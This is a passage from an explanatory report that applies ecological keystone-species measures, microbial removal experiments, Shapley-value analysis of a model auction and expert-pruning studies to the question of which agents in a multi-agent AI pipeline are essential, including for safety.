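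Using ranks avoids the extreme values that come from dividing by a tiny share. The invented checker is fourth of four agents by calls, so using its rank would multiply its impact by 4, whereas dividing by its share of 0.004 multiplies it by 250. But ranks ignore the size of the gaps between agents, so the checker would still be fourth if it made 900 calls. Squaring also removes the sign of each impact, so an agent that caused 12 unsafe answers would score as highly as one that prevented 12. A safety team would need to record the direction of the effect in a separate column.

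Whatever the formula, a keystone score can only be as good as the modelled impacts that go into it. *From data compilation to model validation* (McGregor, Horn and colleagues, 2021) tests this by comparing keystone rankings from two of its several models of Tasman and Golden Bays, a shallow, productive area at the north of New Zealand's South Island. The more detailed model, built in a framework called Atlantis, divides the bays into 25 areas with several depth layers, advances in 12-hour steps, and follows fish and other animals through age classes. The other uses Ecopath with Ecosim, which adds simulation over time to Ecopath. It has the same 51 groups but no map or age classes, and it advances a year at a time.

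McGregor and colleagues measured impacts in the Atlantis model by adding deaths to one group at a time and examining the other groups after 50 simulated years. They then applied the formula from Valls and colleagues and compared the results with the rankings for the Ecopath model. No group was among the leaders in both models. The leading groups in Atlantis were mussels, bottom-dwelling fish, seabirds and dredge oysters, while those in Ecopath were fish-eating reef fish, fish-eating sharks and rays, large open-water fish, and snapper.

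The two rankings also disagreed well beyond the leaders. Across the 30 groups compared, their correlation was 0.19, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Eleven groups fell in the same third of both rankings and seven fell in opposite thirds, compared with about ten and seven if the rankings were shuffled at random.

This disagreement is striking because the models were not independent. McGregor and colleagues developed the Ecopath version as a simplification of the Atlantis one and reused its diets and starting conditions, which should have made agreement more likely. But adding deaths for 50 years is a different test from calculating the effect of a slight increase in biomass, so part of the disagreement may come from the tests rather than the models. Nobody removed these groups from the real bays, so we can't tell which ranking is more accurate. It would be unwise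 to use either one to decide whether to protect mussels over snapper, or the reverse. The same caution applies to using a map of which agents message which to predict the effect of removing one. Microbiologists have since compared predicted keystones with measured ones more directly.

### Thresholds, traits and settings

Power and colleagues thought it premature in 1996 to set a numerical threshold for keystone status. In 2012, Cottee-Jones and Whittaker still found none, and they argued that the abundance clause admits nearly every species, since almost any species is a tiny fraction of its community's biomass. Simple arithmetic supports their argument. In a community of 300 equally abundant species, p is 1/299 for each, so a species whose removal changed the trait by just 1% would score about 3, the same as the invented checker.

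Requiring a large total effect partly answers this objection by excluding species with trivial effects, but this requirement also needs a threshold. Cottee-Jones and Whittaker would drop the proportionality requirement and call any species a keystone if it is "of demonstrable importance for ecosystem function". Their definition reflects how ecologists use the word but doesn't help rank species. The lack of a universal threshold is a smaller problem for the operator of an AI system, who can set a limit for that system alone. For example, a company might decide to protect any agent whose loss would add more than five unsafe answers per 1,000 requests, a rule that uses the total effect and needs no index.

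Another objection, which Power and colleagues accept, is that the score depends on the investigator's choice of trait, area and study length, and on whether abundance is measured by biomass or by number of individuals. They describe a trade-off between flexibility and rigour. Study length alone can determine the result. When James Brown and Edward Heske removed kangaroo rats and related rodents from desert plots, the strong effects took more than ten years to appear, by which time their funding had ended. Fixing the trait and the duration before the removal prevents an investigator from choosing whichever gives the most impressive score, but no single choice is right for every purpose.

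The score also depends on the setting. The sea star's control of mussels, for example, differs between exposed and sheltered shores, which in Oregon were sometimes only tens of metres apart. At one sheltered site, shifting sand rather than predation was the main cause of mussel deaths on the lower shore. Large fruit bats on South Pacific islands are a closer parallel to a checking agent. Power and colleagues list them as keystones on islands where people have exterminated the large fruit-eating birds, but as probably not keystones where the birds survive, because the birds also spread seeds. A bat's importance can therefore rise because other species disappear, even if the bat itself doesn't change. Similarly, deleting one of two agents that catch the same errors could raise the other's score.

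*The Conservation of Seagrass Meadows in the West Sand of Qilianyu Islands* (2026) reports another such shift in keystone scores, across areas with different amounts of seagrass. Fish-eating fish ranked first where seagrass was dense and in the zone between seagrass and coral. Large carnivorous fish ranked first where seagrass was sparse.

Whether a species or an agent is a keystone depends on the setting, which is a good reason to say where and when the label applies. It is a weaker reason to stop measuring, because the variation can be informative. The Oregon comparison helped to explain why the sea star matters where it does. Ecologists have not found a way to identify keystones without measurement. Power and colleagues describe a survey by Bruce Menge and his team of well-studied marine and freshwater systems, which looked for features that would identify a keystone in advance. Strong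 preference for a dominant prey occurred both with and without keystone predation, and none of 11 other features of predators, prey or habitats reliably separated systems with keystone predation from those without it. An agent's job title may be no better at identifying a keystone.

Davic (2003) proposed instead comparing a species' effect with its share of biomass within its own functional group (the species that do a similar job). This avoids comparing a predator with the mass of all the plants around it. In the invented pipeline, however, the checker is the only agent that checks, so it makes 100% of the calls in its group. Its effect would no longer look disproportionate, which would remove the main reason to single it out.

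### Small shares and chance results

Dividing by a small number can make a score unreliable. Cottee-Jones and Whittaker describe how Nicholas Gotelli and colleagues avoided the division for this reason when they studied communities of soil-crust organisms in central Spain. Gotelli's team compared natural samples with and without a given species, and used random reshuffling to judge whether the difference was larger than expected by chance. This method had its own problems, since the presence of a species could reflect soil conditions that nobody had measured.

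The objection applies only partly to agents. An ecologist has to estimate a rare species' biomass, and if the true p is 0.004 but the estimate is 0.002, the score doubles. A call log gives p exactly for the requests in the test, so this source of error largely disappears, although another batch of requests might trigger the checker 15 times or 25. Dividing by a known p also enlarges an effect and its margin of error equally, so the checker's score for unsafe releases is as certain, in percentage terms, as the finding that it prevents 12 of them. But that finding is rough. If unsafe releases occur independently, a count of 13 will often vary by three or four from one run to the next, and runs with 9 and 17 would give scores of −2,000 and −4,000.

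This does damage when a team ranks many agents, most of which do nothing for safety. Suppose the pipeline also had the harmless greeting agent imagined earlier, which runs 20 times, and that in the run without it the system happens to release two unsafe answers instead of one. The greeting agent's score for unsafe releases would be about −250, while the same chance difference in the formatter's test would give the formatter a score of about −4. Chance would tend to fill the top of the list with seldom-used agents, which are the kind the team was hoping to find. Repeating the runs and requiring clear evidence of a total effect before dividing by p both reduce the problem.

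### Total effect or effect per use

A species can matter a great deal without having an effect out of proportion to its abundance. Stuart Hurlbert's 1997 paper, *Functional importance vs keystoneness*, defines a species' functional importance as the sum of the changes in productivity that its removal would cause across all species, ignoring their signs. Abundance is not part of the definition. A river that lost all of its salmon would be seriously harmed, but the ecologist Anne Salomon told Quanta Magazine that removing one salmon would have no huge effect. Salmon are therefore ecologically important but are not keystones under the Hilo definition.

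Some modellers now report effect and abundance separately. *Global Patterns in Ecological Indicators of Marine Food Webs* (2014) distinguishes keystone groups, which have a large effect and low biomass, from structuring groups, which have a large effect and high biomass. *The History of the Brazilian Sardine (Sardinella brasiliensis) Between Two Fishery Collapses* (2024) sorts groups by high or low impact and high or low biomass, with an intermediate class for the rest. Unlike a single ratio, both schemes show whether a high score comes from a large effect or from a very small share.

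The total effect is the right quantity for deciding which parts of a system to protect. Suppose the invented company adds a privacy filter that runs on all 1,000 answers, and removing it would cause 30 more unsafe releases, about as severe as those the checker prevents. The intact system still produces 999 safe completions.

| Agent | Calls | Unsafe answers prevented | Prevented per call | CI for safe completions |
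|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy filter | 1,000 | 30 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Checker | 20 | 12 | 0.6 | 3.6 |

The checker scores 24 times as high as the filter on community importance. But if the company could protect only one of them through the next update, it should choose the filter, which prevents two and a half times as many unsafe answers. The number of calls the filter needs to stop those answers makes no difference to the users who would otherwise see them. The checker still deserves protection because it prevents 12 unsafe answers per 1,000 requests, a contribution that its low usage makes easy to overlook. Dividing that number by p does not strengthen the case for protecting it.

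Effect per use is the better quantity when usage is about to change or when each call uses a limited resource. If the company expects hazardous requests to rise from 20 to 100 per 1,000, multiplying 0.6 by 100 gives a forecast of 60 unsafe answers prevented, provided the new requests resemble the old ones. If its staff have time to review only 20 calls by hand, the checker's 20 calls involve decisions with far more at stake than a random 20 of the filter's. For these purposes, dividing the 12 prevented answers by the checker's own 20 calls is simpler than using p, which changes whenever another agent is called more often.

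An average per call can still mislead a company that wants to use an agent more widely. The present rule sends the checker the 20 requests on plainly hazardous subjects. Extending it to the next 20 might prevent several more unsafe answers or none, and the company can't tell which from the figure of 0.6. To decide, it needs the derivative form of the index, or at least the idea behind it, which is to widen the rule slightly, rerun the same requests and count the change in unsafe answers.

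## Removing one microbe at a time: predicted and measured keystones

The two models of Tasman and Golden Bays ranked keystones differently, and nobody could remove all the mussels from the bays to test which ranking was better. Microbiologists can run that kind of test by growing a community from separate cultures of bacteria with one species left out, comparing it with the full community, and repeating this for each species. An AI team can similarly rebuild a pipeline without one of its agents, so these communities are the closest biological match to a pipeline.

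Outside the laboratory, microbiologists are more like an operator who has only the logs. DNA sequencing shows which species a sample contains and in what proportions, but not what would happen if one were missing. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying keystone species in microbial communities using deep learning*, point out that current antimicrobials can't remove each species in turn from a community as complex as the human gut, and that trying would raise ethical problems. Researchers have therefore developed ways to guess from survey data which species matter. Several studies have compared these guesses with simulated or real removals, with mixed results.

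### Position in a co-occurrence network

One popular method starts from a *co-occurrence network*. Each species is a point, and a line links two species if, across many samples, their abundances rise and fall together or move in opposite directions more consistently than chance would explain. Researchers then look for keystones among the species in prominent positions in the network.

In *Deciphering microbial interactions and detecting keystone species with co-occurrence networks*, Berry and Widder (2014) tested this on simulated communities, where they knew every interaction because they had set it. In their equations, each species grows towards a ceiling, and other species raise or lower its growth by fixed amounts. They deleted each species in turn from communities averaging 50 species, let the rest settle, and counted how many more species disappeared. They then compared that count with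 four measures of the deleted species' position in the network.

| Measure | Meaning | Typical value for a keystone in the co-occurrence network |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Number of links a species has | High |
| Betweenness | How often it lies on the shortest path between two others | Low |
| Closeness | How near it is to all the others along the links | High |
| Transitivity | How many of its neighbours are linked to each other | High |

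A classifier that combined the four measures identified keystones, defined as species whose loss eliminated at least two others, with about 85% accuracy. In the network of true interactions, however, none of the measures showed a strong pattern. More damaging losses affected more species indirectly, through one or more others, as happened to the sponge at Mukkaw Bay. The species whose loss did the most damage did not have many direct interactions.

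The inferred map works better than the true one, probably because correlations also pick up indirect effects. Two species that never interact may vary together because both depend on a third. A line between them is a mistake in a map of direct interactions, but it gives some information about how far the third species' influence spreads.

A classifier with 85% accuracy can also produce mostly false positives when keystones are rare. Suppose 5 species in a community of 100 are keystones, and the classifier correctly identifies 85% of keystones and 85% of other species. It will find about 4 of the 5 keystones and wrongly flag about 14 of the other 95 species, so fewer than a quarter of the species it flags will be keystones. Berry and Widder noted that some species of little importance had the same network properties as keystones.

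The links became unreliable under several conditions. With fewer than about 25 samples, the network contained many false links. False links also multiplied when more than 20–30% of the species could live in only one of two habitats, because species that shared a habitat appeared to interact. Dense interactions had the same effect, especially around *hubs*, the species with the most interactions. Links were also unreliable in communities of only 10 to 20 species, because each species had as many partners as in a larger community, so a greater share of all possible pairs interacted. Berry and Widder did not measure how these conditions affected the keystone classifier, but its inputs come from the links.

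Most agent pipelines would fall into this unfavourable range because they have few members and most of them are in contact. They would also have an equivalent of the habitat problem. If hazardous requests triggered both a checker and a search agent, the two would appear together in the logs even if neither affected the other.

Network position predicted keystones less well in a study by Wang and colleagues. They simulated samples of 50 species drawn from a pool of 100 and scored each species by how much its removal changed the proportions of the rest, multiplied by one minus its own share of the community. The correlation between this score and either degree or betweenness ranged from −0.28 to −0.02, so well-connected species were, if anything, slightly less important. In laboratory data on 20 communities assembled from eight soil bacteria, the true keystone, meaning the species with the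 highest score, also had the highest degree in 8 communities and the highest betweenness in 5.

A deep-learning model identified the keystone species in 17 of 20 communities. It had learned from samples to predict the proportions of species in a community from a list of those present, so the researchers could delete a species from the list and see the predicted change. This is much better than network position, though 20 communities is a small test. The method also needs records of many different combinations of species, and a log from a pipeline that always has the same agents available would contain little of that variation.

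The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because Berry and Widder counted lost species and used four measures together, while Wang and colleagues measured shifts in proportions and tested two measures separately. But the field also disagrees about whether keystones have high or low betweenness. *Networks as tools for defining emergent properties of microbiomes and their stability* (Kajihara and Hynson, 2024) describes studies that identify keystones by high degree and high betweenness, whereas the simulated keystones had low betweenness. It recommends using such networks to generate hypotheses, not to validate them.

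The recent paper *Quorum-sensing microbial dark matter enables core functions in wastewater microbiomes* selects keystones by their position in a network of 986 species, then checks them by deleting species from a trained model like the one Wang and colleagues built. Both steps use survey records of the same species' abundances, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than physically removing a species would provide.

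### Comparing samples with and without a species

A different approach avoids networks of species altogether. Natural samples differ in which species they contain, so a survey includes many accidental versions of a removal experiment. Amit and Bashan (2023), in *Top-down identification of keystone taxa in the microbiome*, score a species by dividing the samples into those that contain it and those that don't. They delete the species itself from every sample and rescale the rest to add up to 1, so that the score reflects only changes among the others. They then measure how different the two groups are, in three ways:

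- D1 is the average dissimilarity between a sample with the species and a sample without it, over all such pairs.
- D2 is the dissimilarity between the average sample with the species and the average sample without it.
- Q links the most similar samples to each other and measures how much more often linked samples agree on whether the species is present than chance would predict.

An invented example with two other species, A and B, shows how D1 and D2 differ. Suppose one sample with the species is 80% A and 20% B, another is 20% A and 80% B, and both samples without it are half and half. If dissimilarity is half the sum of the absolute differences, each sample with the species differs from each sample without it by 0.3, so D1 is 0.3. The average sample with the species is also half and half, so D2 is 0 despite these differences.

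D1 has the opposite weakness because it can be above zero even when a species' presence makes no difference. If the two samples without the species were also 80–20 and 20–80, the four pairs would differ by 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0, and D1 would again be 0.3. A D1 score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the scores of other species in the same survey. Amit and Bashan call a species a candidate keystone if its score is more than two standard deviations above the average.

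All three measures identified a simulated species whose effects on others the researchers had multiplied by ten. In gut samples from 107 healthy people, 3.1% to 4.6% of bacterial types scored above the threshold, depending on the measure, compared with the 2.2% that Amit and Bashan give for a normal distribution. That excess is modest, and some types will usually score above such a threshold even in a community where none matters much more than the others.

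The most relevant test used bacteria from the leaves of *Arabidopsis*, a common laboratory plant. Scores from one survey correlated at 0.79 with the effects a separate study had measured by removing bacteria. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only a few selected species.

The main weakness is confounding. People differ in diet, genetics and way of life, and any of these could change both the presence of one species and the abundance of the rest. A species may also be absent because the others have changed. To reduce the first problem, Amit and Bashan used pairs of stool samples from 121 people, taken one to twelve months apart, and compared the two samples from each person in whom a species had appeared or disappeared. Across 509 bacterial types, the scores from these comparisons correlated with the original D1 scores at 0.38. The top 5% of the two lists had 11 types in common,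 where chance would give one or two. So differences between people don't fully explain the original scores, but a change in one person's diet between visits could still have affected both the species and its neighbours.

High-scoring species also tended to appear and disappear together. Amit and Bashan suggest that such a group may contain one or a few true keystones and several "satellite" species that accompany them. They leave telling the two apart to future work. They describe their scores as a way to choose species for removal experiments, which they regard as the only direct way to identify a keystone.

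The same comparison would give a seriously wrong answer for the invented customer-service pipeline. Its checker runs only on the 20 hazardous requests in 1,000, and the intact system releases one unsafe answer. If that answer came from a hazardous request, the unsafe rate would be 5% when the checker ran and 0% when it didn't. The checker would therefore appear to make answers less safe, although removing it adds 12 unsafe answers. The planner, writer and formatter would have no score because they run on every request, so there are no records without them to compare. Amit and Bashan's method likewise can't score species present in every sample.

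### Sixteen marine bacteria and no keystone

*Structured interactions explain the absence of keystone species in synthetic microcosms* (Pearl Mizrahi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough removal experiment in this group, which found no keystones to predict. The researchers used 16 species of bacteria from coastal seawater and eight growth media. Seven media contained a single carbon source, from simple molecules such as acetate and glucose to long chains such as glycogen, and the eighth contained a mixture. In each medium, the researchers started one community with all 16 species and 16 more with a different species left out of each. This made 128 leave-one-out communities, each grown in two or three copies. The communities went through seven two-day rounds of growth, with a fortieth of each culture used to start the next round. The researchers then used sequencing to find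 which species had survived.

The main outcome was the number of other species whose survival changed. A *secondary extinction* was the loss of a species that survived in the full community, and a *secondary invasion* was the survival of a species that didn't survive in the full community. Pearl Mizrahi and colleagues defined a keystone as a species whose absence caused several such changes.

| Other species whose survival changed | Leave-one-out communities |
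|---|---|
| None | 115 |
| One | 12 |
| Two | 1 |

Eleven of the 12 single changes were invasions, in which another species took the place of the missing one. The community with two changes lacked the dominant species on acetate. That species was the most abundant, so its effect was hardly out of proportion to its numbers, and the researchers did not count it as a keystone. They also found no keystones when they analyzed the overall change in proportions and significant changes in the abundance of individual species.

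The figure of 115 out of 128 somewhat overstates how resilient the communities were. Many of the 16 species died out even in the full community, which ended with between 1 and 12 survivors depending on the medium. Leaving out a species that would have died out anyway is a weak test of resilience, and the survivor counts imply that at least about 50 of the 128 cases were of this kind. On raffinose, a sugar, five species survived in the full community, and for three of those five, leaving the species out let in a newcomer. Replacement was fairly common there, but it never led to a cascade, and the conclusion that there were no keystones still holds.

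That conclusion depends on the outcome measured. In some communities, total growth and composition changed even when the same microbes survived. Removing the invented checker doesn't stop any other agent from running, so the checker would score zero on a test that counted only which agents still worked, even though its removal leads to 12 additional unsafe answers.

The experiment also left each species out from the start rather than removing it from an established community. Pearl Mizrahi and colleagues expect a true keystone to show up either way, but this design can't test that. They also acknowledge that the communities might have kept changing after the seventh round. Neither problem would arise in quite the same form with agents, which a team can remove before a run or partway through.

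### Why theory predicted more damage

Many theoretical studies, including Berry and Widder's, suggest that keystones should be common, so Pearl Mizrahi and colleagues had reason to expect them. They also built a model of 16 competing species, drawing the strength of each interaction independently at random. On average, the most damaging removal in a simulated community changed the survival of 4.4 other species. A quarter of all simulated removals changed the survival of two or more other species, compared with 1 in 128 in the laboratory.

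The random model left out a large difference between the species, which was how well each grew alone. The maximum population that a species can sustain on its own is its *carrying capacity*. Measuring each population as a share of its own carrying capacity changes the strength of the interactions:

effect of species j on species i = (carrying capacity of j / carrying capacity of i) × original interaction strength

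In an invented example, two species have carrying capacities of 1.8 and 0.2 and an original interaction strength of 0.5 in both directions. The effect of the species with the larger capacity on the other is (1.8 / 0.2) × 0.5 = 4.5, and the reverse effect is (0.2 / 1.8) × 0.5, or about 0.06. The result is a hierarchy in which nearly every species strongly affects those that grow poorly and weakly affects those that grow well.

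When carrying capacities varied in the model, the most damaging removal changed the survival of only 1.9 other species on average, and 95% of removals changed one or none. Further simulations tested the two sides of the hierarchy separately. Making some species generally more harmful to others did not affect the number of these secondary changes, but making some species generally more vulnerable reduced it. The researchers suggest that a vulnerable species faces similar pressure from all its competitors, so it remains under pressure when one disappears.

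Two kinds of evidence support this explanation. The revised model predicted that invasions would be more common than extinctions, and they were in the laboratory. The researchers also grew each species in liquid that another species had already used. A species harmed by one of these liquids tended to be harmed by the others, much more consistently than in shuffled data. This experiment would miss effects that need direct contact between species. The hierarchy is a good explanation for these 16 species, but nobody has shown that it is why other communities lack keystones.

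Competition for sugar has no obvious equivalent among agents in a pipeline. More generally, though, the expected number of keystones depends heavily on what a model assumes about interactions. A simulation in which agents influence each other at random could produce many load-bearing agents that the real system doesn't have.

Other laboratory communities do have keystones. Pearl Mizrahi and colleagues cite a study of seven species from maize roots in which removing *Enterobacter cloacae* eliminated five of the other six. They suggest that careful selection of the seven species may explain the difference. In two studies of synthetic gut communities, no removal caused more than two secondary changes, much like the marine experiment. In *A microbiologist’s field guide to community ecology*, Beldi, Henderson and colleagues (2026) say it is still unclear how common microbial keystones are, partly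 because microbiologists have not agreed on a definition. Garza, Gonze and Faust (2026) argue that recent experiments show the concept is still relevant. Both views are compatible with the removal results, which show a keystone in only some communities.

### When a search finds none

A pipeline may therefore have no load-bearing agent. Any ranking has a top entry, and a threshold based on standard deviations will often select at least one agent, so neither method can easily show this. A team can allow for that result by choosing a minimum effect in advance. Under the limit suggested earlier, an agent needs protection if losing it would add more than five unsafe answers per 1,000 requests, and quite possibly no agent in a given system meets that condition.

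Agents can be collectively important even when a test of single removals finds no keystone. If two agents catch the same errors, each can appear dispensable while the other is present. A team that deleted both after testing each separately would not have measured the effect of losing both, which requires removing them together. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Microbiology and Microbiome Research* (2024), Wang and colleagues' method can be extended from single microbial species to any combination of them, which would let researchers look for keystone duos and trios.

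The test also needs enough requests that trigger the agent to make a finding of no harm reliable. Suppose an agent runs on 20 of 1,000 requests and removing it causes no additional unsafe answers. If the agent prevented harm in more than about 14% of the requests that trigger it, a test with 20 such requests would reveal at least one case 95% of the time. The team can therefore be fairly confident that losing the agent would add no more than about 3 unsafe answers per 1,000 requests, provided future requests resemble the tested ones. That is below the limit of five, so the team can leave the agent off the protected list. If the agent had run on only 5 of the 1,000 requests, the same result could not rule out harm in up to about 45% of the requests that trigger it, which would matter a great deal if such requests became more common.

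## Selection share and measured contribution when models share work

An agent can have several jobs in a system, and a usage count may cover only one of them. If a system picks one model for each task, the obvious count is each model's share of tasks, which leaves out any help a rarely picked model may give in choosing which model gets the task. Published figures for an auction between four language models include both each model's share of tasks and its estimated contribution to the accuracy of the whole system.

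### How the auction works

Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, used four models from the Qwen3 family. They have 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a rough measure of a model's size, and the paper calls them 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B. Their prices rise with size, from $0.05 to $0.36 per million tokens. Each task goes through five steps:

1. Every model writes a short plan, which serves as its bid.
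2. All four models score every plan from 0 to 5, including their own.
3. A formula gives each plan a cost, based on the model's price and the plan's length, and a value, based on the scores and on how unpredictable the plan's wording is. The plan with the lowest cost minus value takes the lead.
4. Every model cheaper than the leader rewrites its plan after seeing winning and losing plans for similar past tasks, which the system keeps in a shared memory. A rewritten plan that beats the leader's takes its place.
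5. The winning model carries out its plan.

Alazraki and colleagues ran the auction on 753 tasks, 354 of web research and 399 of coding, which take people from a few seconds to an hour. It solved 67.3% of the research tasks and 61.1% of the coding tasks, compared with 63.8% and 58.4% for the 32B model alone. The auction also lowered the price per million tokens by 42% for research and 25% for coding.

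A count of completed tasks covers only the fifth step. Token counts would also mostly miss the other four, because the whole auction uses less than 1% of the tokens.

### Two versions of the system

To estimate each model's contribution, Alazraki and colleagues calculated its average marginal effect on accuracy, or Shapley value. When they removed a model, they removed it from every role, so it could not bid, judge or supply plans to the memory. They then scaled the values so the four models' shares add up to 100%. The table shows the 32B model's share.

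| Time a person needs | Search, without memory | Search, with memory | Coding, without memory | Coding, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 seconds | 30.0% | 23.9% | 28.7% | 25.8% |
| 6 to 30 seconds | 30.2% | 24.8% | 31.4% | 29.7% |
| 30 seconds to 2.5 minutes | 33.9% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 25.0% |
| 2.5 to 12.5 minutes | 36.2% | 30.0% | 56.8% | 23.7% |
| 12.5 to 60 minutes | 47.2% | 33.1% | 65.8% | 30.4% |

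Without memory, the auction stops after step 3, and the 32B model has the largest share in all ten groups. Alazraki and colleagues point out that it does not always do the most tasks. On search, it did 20% to 44% of the tasks, depending on difficulty, while the 14B model did 29% to 55%. They attribute the difference to the 32B model's work as a judge, which helps the system even when a cheaper model does the task.

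This comparison appears to mix two versions of the system. The 32B model leads in every group only in the version without memory, but the task shares seem to come from the version with memory. The prices make this fairly clear. In the easiest coding group, the 32B model did 22% of the tasks. Even if the next most expensive model had done all the rest, the average price would have been 0.22 × $0.36 + 0.78 × $0.16, or about $0.20 per million tokens. The version without memory averaged $0.22, which is too high for that share, while the version with memory averaged $0.18, which is consistent with it.

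The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the 32B model's share of the work without memory. In the four harder coding groups, the average price was between $0.28 and $0.32, which is possible only if the 32B model did more than half the tasks. It was both the busiest model and the largest contributor in those groups, so there is no gap between usage and contribution for its judging to explain. There may be a gap in the easiest coding group and most of the search groups, where the prices don't show which model was busiest.

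### Shares from the version with memory

The results differ when both figures come from the version with memory. In this table, a single value covers all tasks, and a range spans the five difficulty levels.

| Model | Search tasks done | Share of contribution, search | Coding tasks done | Share of contribution, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 11% | 7–26% | 5% | 9–26% |
| 4B and 8B together | 12–37% | 31–50% | 7–32% | 36–51% |
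| 32B | 20–44% | 24–33% | 60% | 24–30% |

Task counts now understate the small models' contribution and overstate that of the 32B model. The 4B model did about 5% of the coding tasks, but its share of the contribution was at least 9% at every level of difficulty. The 32B model did about 70% of the coding tasks outside the easiest group, but its share of the contribution there was 24% to 30%. It was the top contributor in only two of the ten groups, and in another group all four models tied at 25%.

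One reason is that the auction often gives the 32B model work that a cheaper model could do. Alazraki and colleagues ran every model on every task and found that, of the tasks that went to the 32B model, the 4B model would have solved 61% of those in search, and the 4B or 8B model more than half of those in coding. A high task share therefore partly reflects a cautious selection rule.

Adding memory raised overall accuracy only slightly, from 66.4% to 67.3% on search and from 59.9% to 61.1% on coding. But in the hardest coding group, it cut the 32B model's share of the contribution from 65.8% to 30.4%, and the 14B model moved into first place. This is probably because small models can replace the large one more easily once they can improve their bids. A team that had ranked the models before adding memory would have seen little in the accuracy figures to suggest that its ranking was out of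 date.

Task shares also shift as the memory fills. The 4B model had done 3.7% of search tasks early in the run and 11.1% by the end, so its measured share depends on when someone reads the log, even if the design stays the same.

### Shared credit and the effect of removal

When any model could have solved a task, the Shapley calculation splits the credit between the models, so a model's Shapley share doesn't measure the fraction of accuracy the system would lose if an operator switched that model off. On the easiest search tasks, the system with memory scored 91.3%, and the three larger models together had 74% of the contribution. But the 4B model alone solves about 76% of those tasks, so losing the other three would lower accuracy by roughly 15 points.

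Some of the shares also rest on very few successes. The hardest search group has 32 tasks, and the version without memory solved 5 of them. The 32B model's 47.2% is its share of the credit for those five. The published shares have no margins of error.

### Taking a model off the jury

Shapley values combine everything a model does, so they can't show how much of its contribution comes from judging. Alazraki and colleagues tested judging separately by removing one judge at a time from the version with memory.

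| Judge removed | Search accuracy | Coding accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 61.1% |
| 4B | 65.3% | 58.2% |
| 8B | 65.3% | 59.5% |
| 14B | 66.9% | 59.2% |
| 32B | 65.7% | 59.0% |

Judging matters, which supports part of the explanation for the gap. Removing the 4B judge lowered coding accuracy to about the level of the 32B model working alone and raised the price on search tasks from $0.21 to $0.28 per million tokens. But the 32B model does not stand out as a judge, so its judging alone is unlikely to explain why it was the top contributor without memory. A simpler explanation is that it is the best of the four at doing the tasks, especially the hard ones.

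The system's settings would not have singled out the 4B judge either. For coding tasks, the formula gives most weight to the 32B model's scores, yet removing the 4B model's scores lowered performance more. Removing the 4B judge caused a 2.9-point fall, or about 12 coding tasks. The order of the judges is uncertain, though, because the difference between removing the 4B and 32B judges is about 3 tasks.

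The 32B model also sets the bid that the others have to beat, which the task counts don't show. The 14B model rewrites its plan only when the 32B model is leading, and it did so on 62% of search tasks and 77% of coding tasks. Those figures are somewhat higher than the average prices imply, but they suggest that the 32B model often led the first round and then lost the task to a cheaper model with a better plan.

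The judges scored whether a plan was likely to succeed, and the experiment did not measure harm. The results show that a model can affect a system's accuracy through work that a task count leaves out, but they don't identify a model that keeps the system safe. To find one, a team would have to include harmful requests and count unsafe outputs with each model removed, once from the jury alone and once from the whole system.

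### Pruning experts inside a single model

Engineers who shrink *mixture-of-experts* models also have to choose between counting how often a part is used and measuring its effect. Some layers of these models contain many small networks called experts. For each token, a router picks a few experts and combines their weighted outputs. Experts are not agents, because they have no role or instructions, but engineers can count exactly how often the router picks each one. To save memory, engineers delete, or *prune*, some experts, and the router then chooses from the rest, as *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) describes.

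The simplest rule deletes the experts that the router picks least often. *REAP the Experts* (2025) argues that this treats all uses as equally important and risks deleting specialists, which the router rarely picks but which contribute a lot when it does. The paper proposes a different score:

REAP score = average of (router weight × size of the expert's output), over the tokens sent to that expert

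Suppose one expert receives 900 tokens and has an average weighted output of 0.1, while another receives 20 tokens and averages 2. Pruning by frequency deletes the second expert, while REAP deletes the first. The total weighted outputs are 900 × 0.1 = 90 for the first and 20 × 2 = 40 for the second, so a rule based on totals would also delete the second. *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning* (2026) fits many of these rules into one formula, with a single setting that switches between the total and the average.

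REAP therefore measures effect per use and, like the community importance index, can favour a part whose total effect is small.

Neither kind of score measures what happens after a deletion. *RAZOR* (2026) proves this with a small counterexample, and the single numbers in this table reproduce its results. Three experts have equal weights, so the layer's output is their average. The last three columns show how far that average moves when one expert is deleted.

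| Experts' outputs | Average | First deleted | Second deleted | Third deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 3, 10 | 7 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| −8, −3, 10 | −0.33 | 3.83 | 1.33 | 5.17 |

The outputs have absolute values of 8, 3 and 10 in both rows, so a rule based on weight and output size would delete the second expert each time. Deleting it does the least harm in the second row but the most in the first, where its output is furthest from the average. The harm depends on how an expert's output relates to the other experts' outputs, which a score calculated for one expert at a time leaves out. The movement in this table is itself only a proxy for the effect on the model's final answers.

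*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) compares such scores with actual removals. It switches off experts for individual tokens in three models to test four statistics, including how often the router uses an expert and the size of the expert's output. It concludes that pruning methods based on these statistics "do not succeed by identifying dispensable experts". This null result could mean that the test was too weak to detect anything. A control test on routing weights with the same sample size did find a significant effect, but only one, so it offers only a little reassurance.

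Yet frequency often works in practice. According to *FN-Prune* (2026), it predicts the damage from removal well enough for quality to decline smoothly when engineers prune a moderate share of the experts. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) reports that frequency was an effective guide to importance across several models. Combining all the router's signals gave the best results overall, but the paper's methods use frequency by default because it is simple and nearly as good. These methods also account for redundancy between experts, so their success isn't due to frequency alone.

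Both sets of findings can be right if many experts are replaceable, because a rule could then safely delete a moderate number of them without being good at identifying which ones matter. Routing also changes after a deletion. *TENP* (2026) reports that the router picked some of the surviving experts much more often and others less often than before, so the original counts no longer described the model.

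Frequency is a weaker guide when the sample of text differs from what the model will later process. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) selects experts for deletion using a pruning score that includes frequency, and compares counts from general text with counts from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In three models, the least-used of the selected experts received about 10, 25 and 28 times fewer tokens per million with the maths problems than with general text. An expert that is rarely used in such a sample may be used mainly for other subjects. In one of the models, five of the deleted experts had each received only 39 to 128 tokens of maths text, too few to fit the small substitutes meant to replace them.

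## Removing or replacing agents on four task benchmarks

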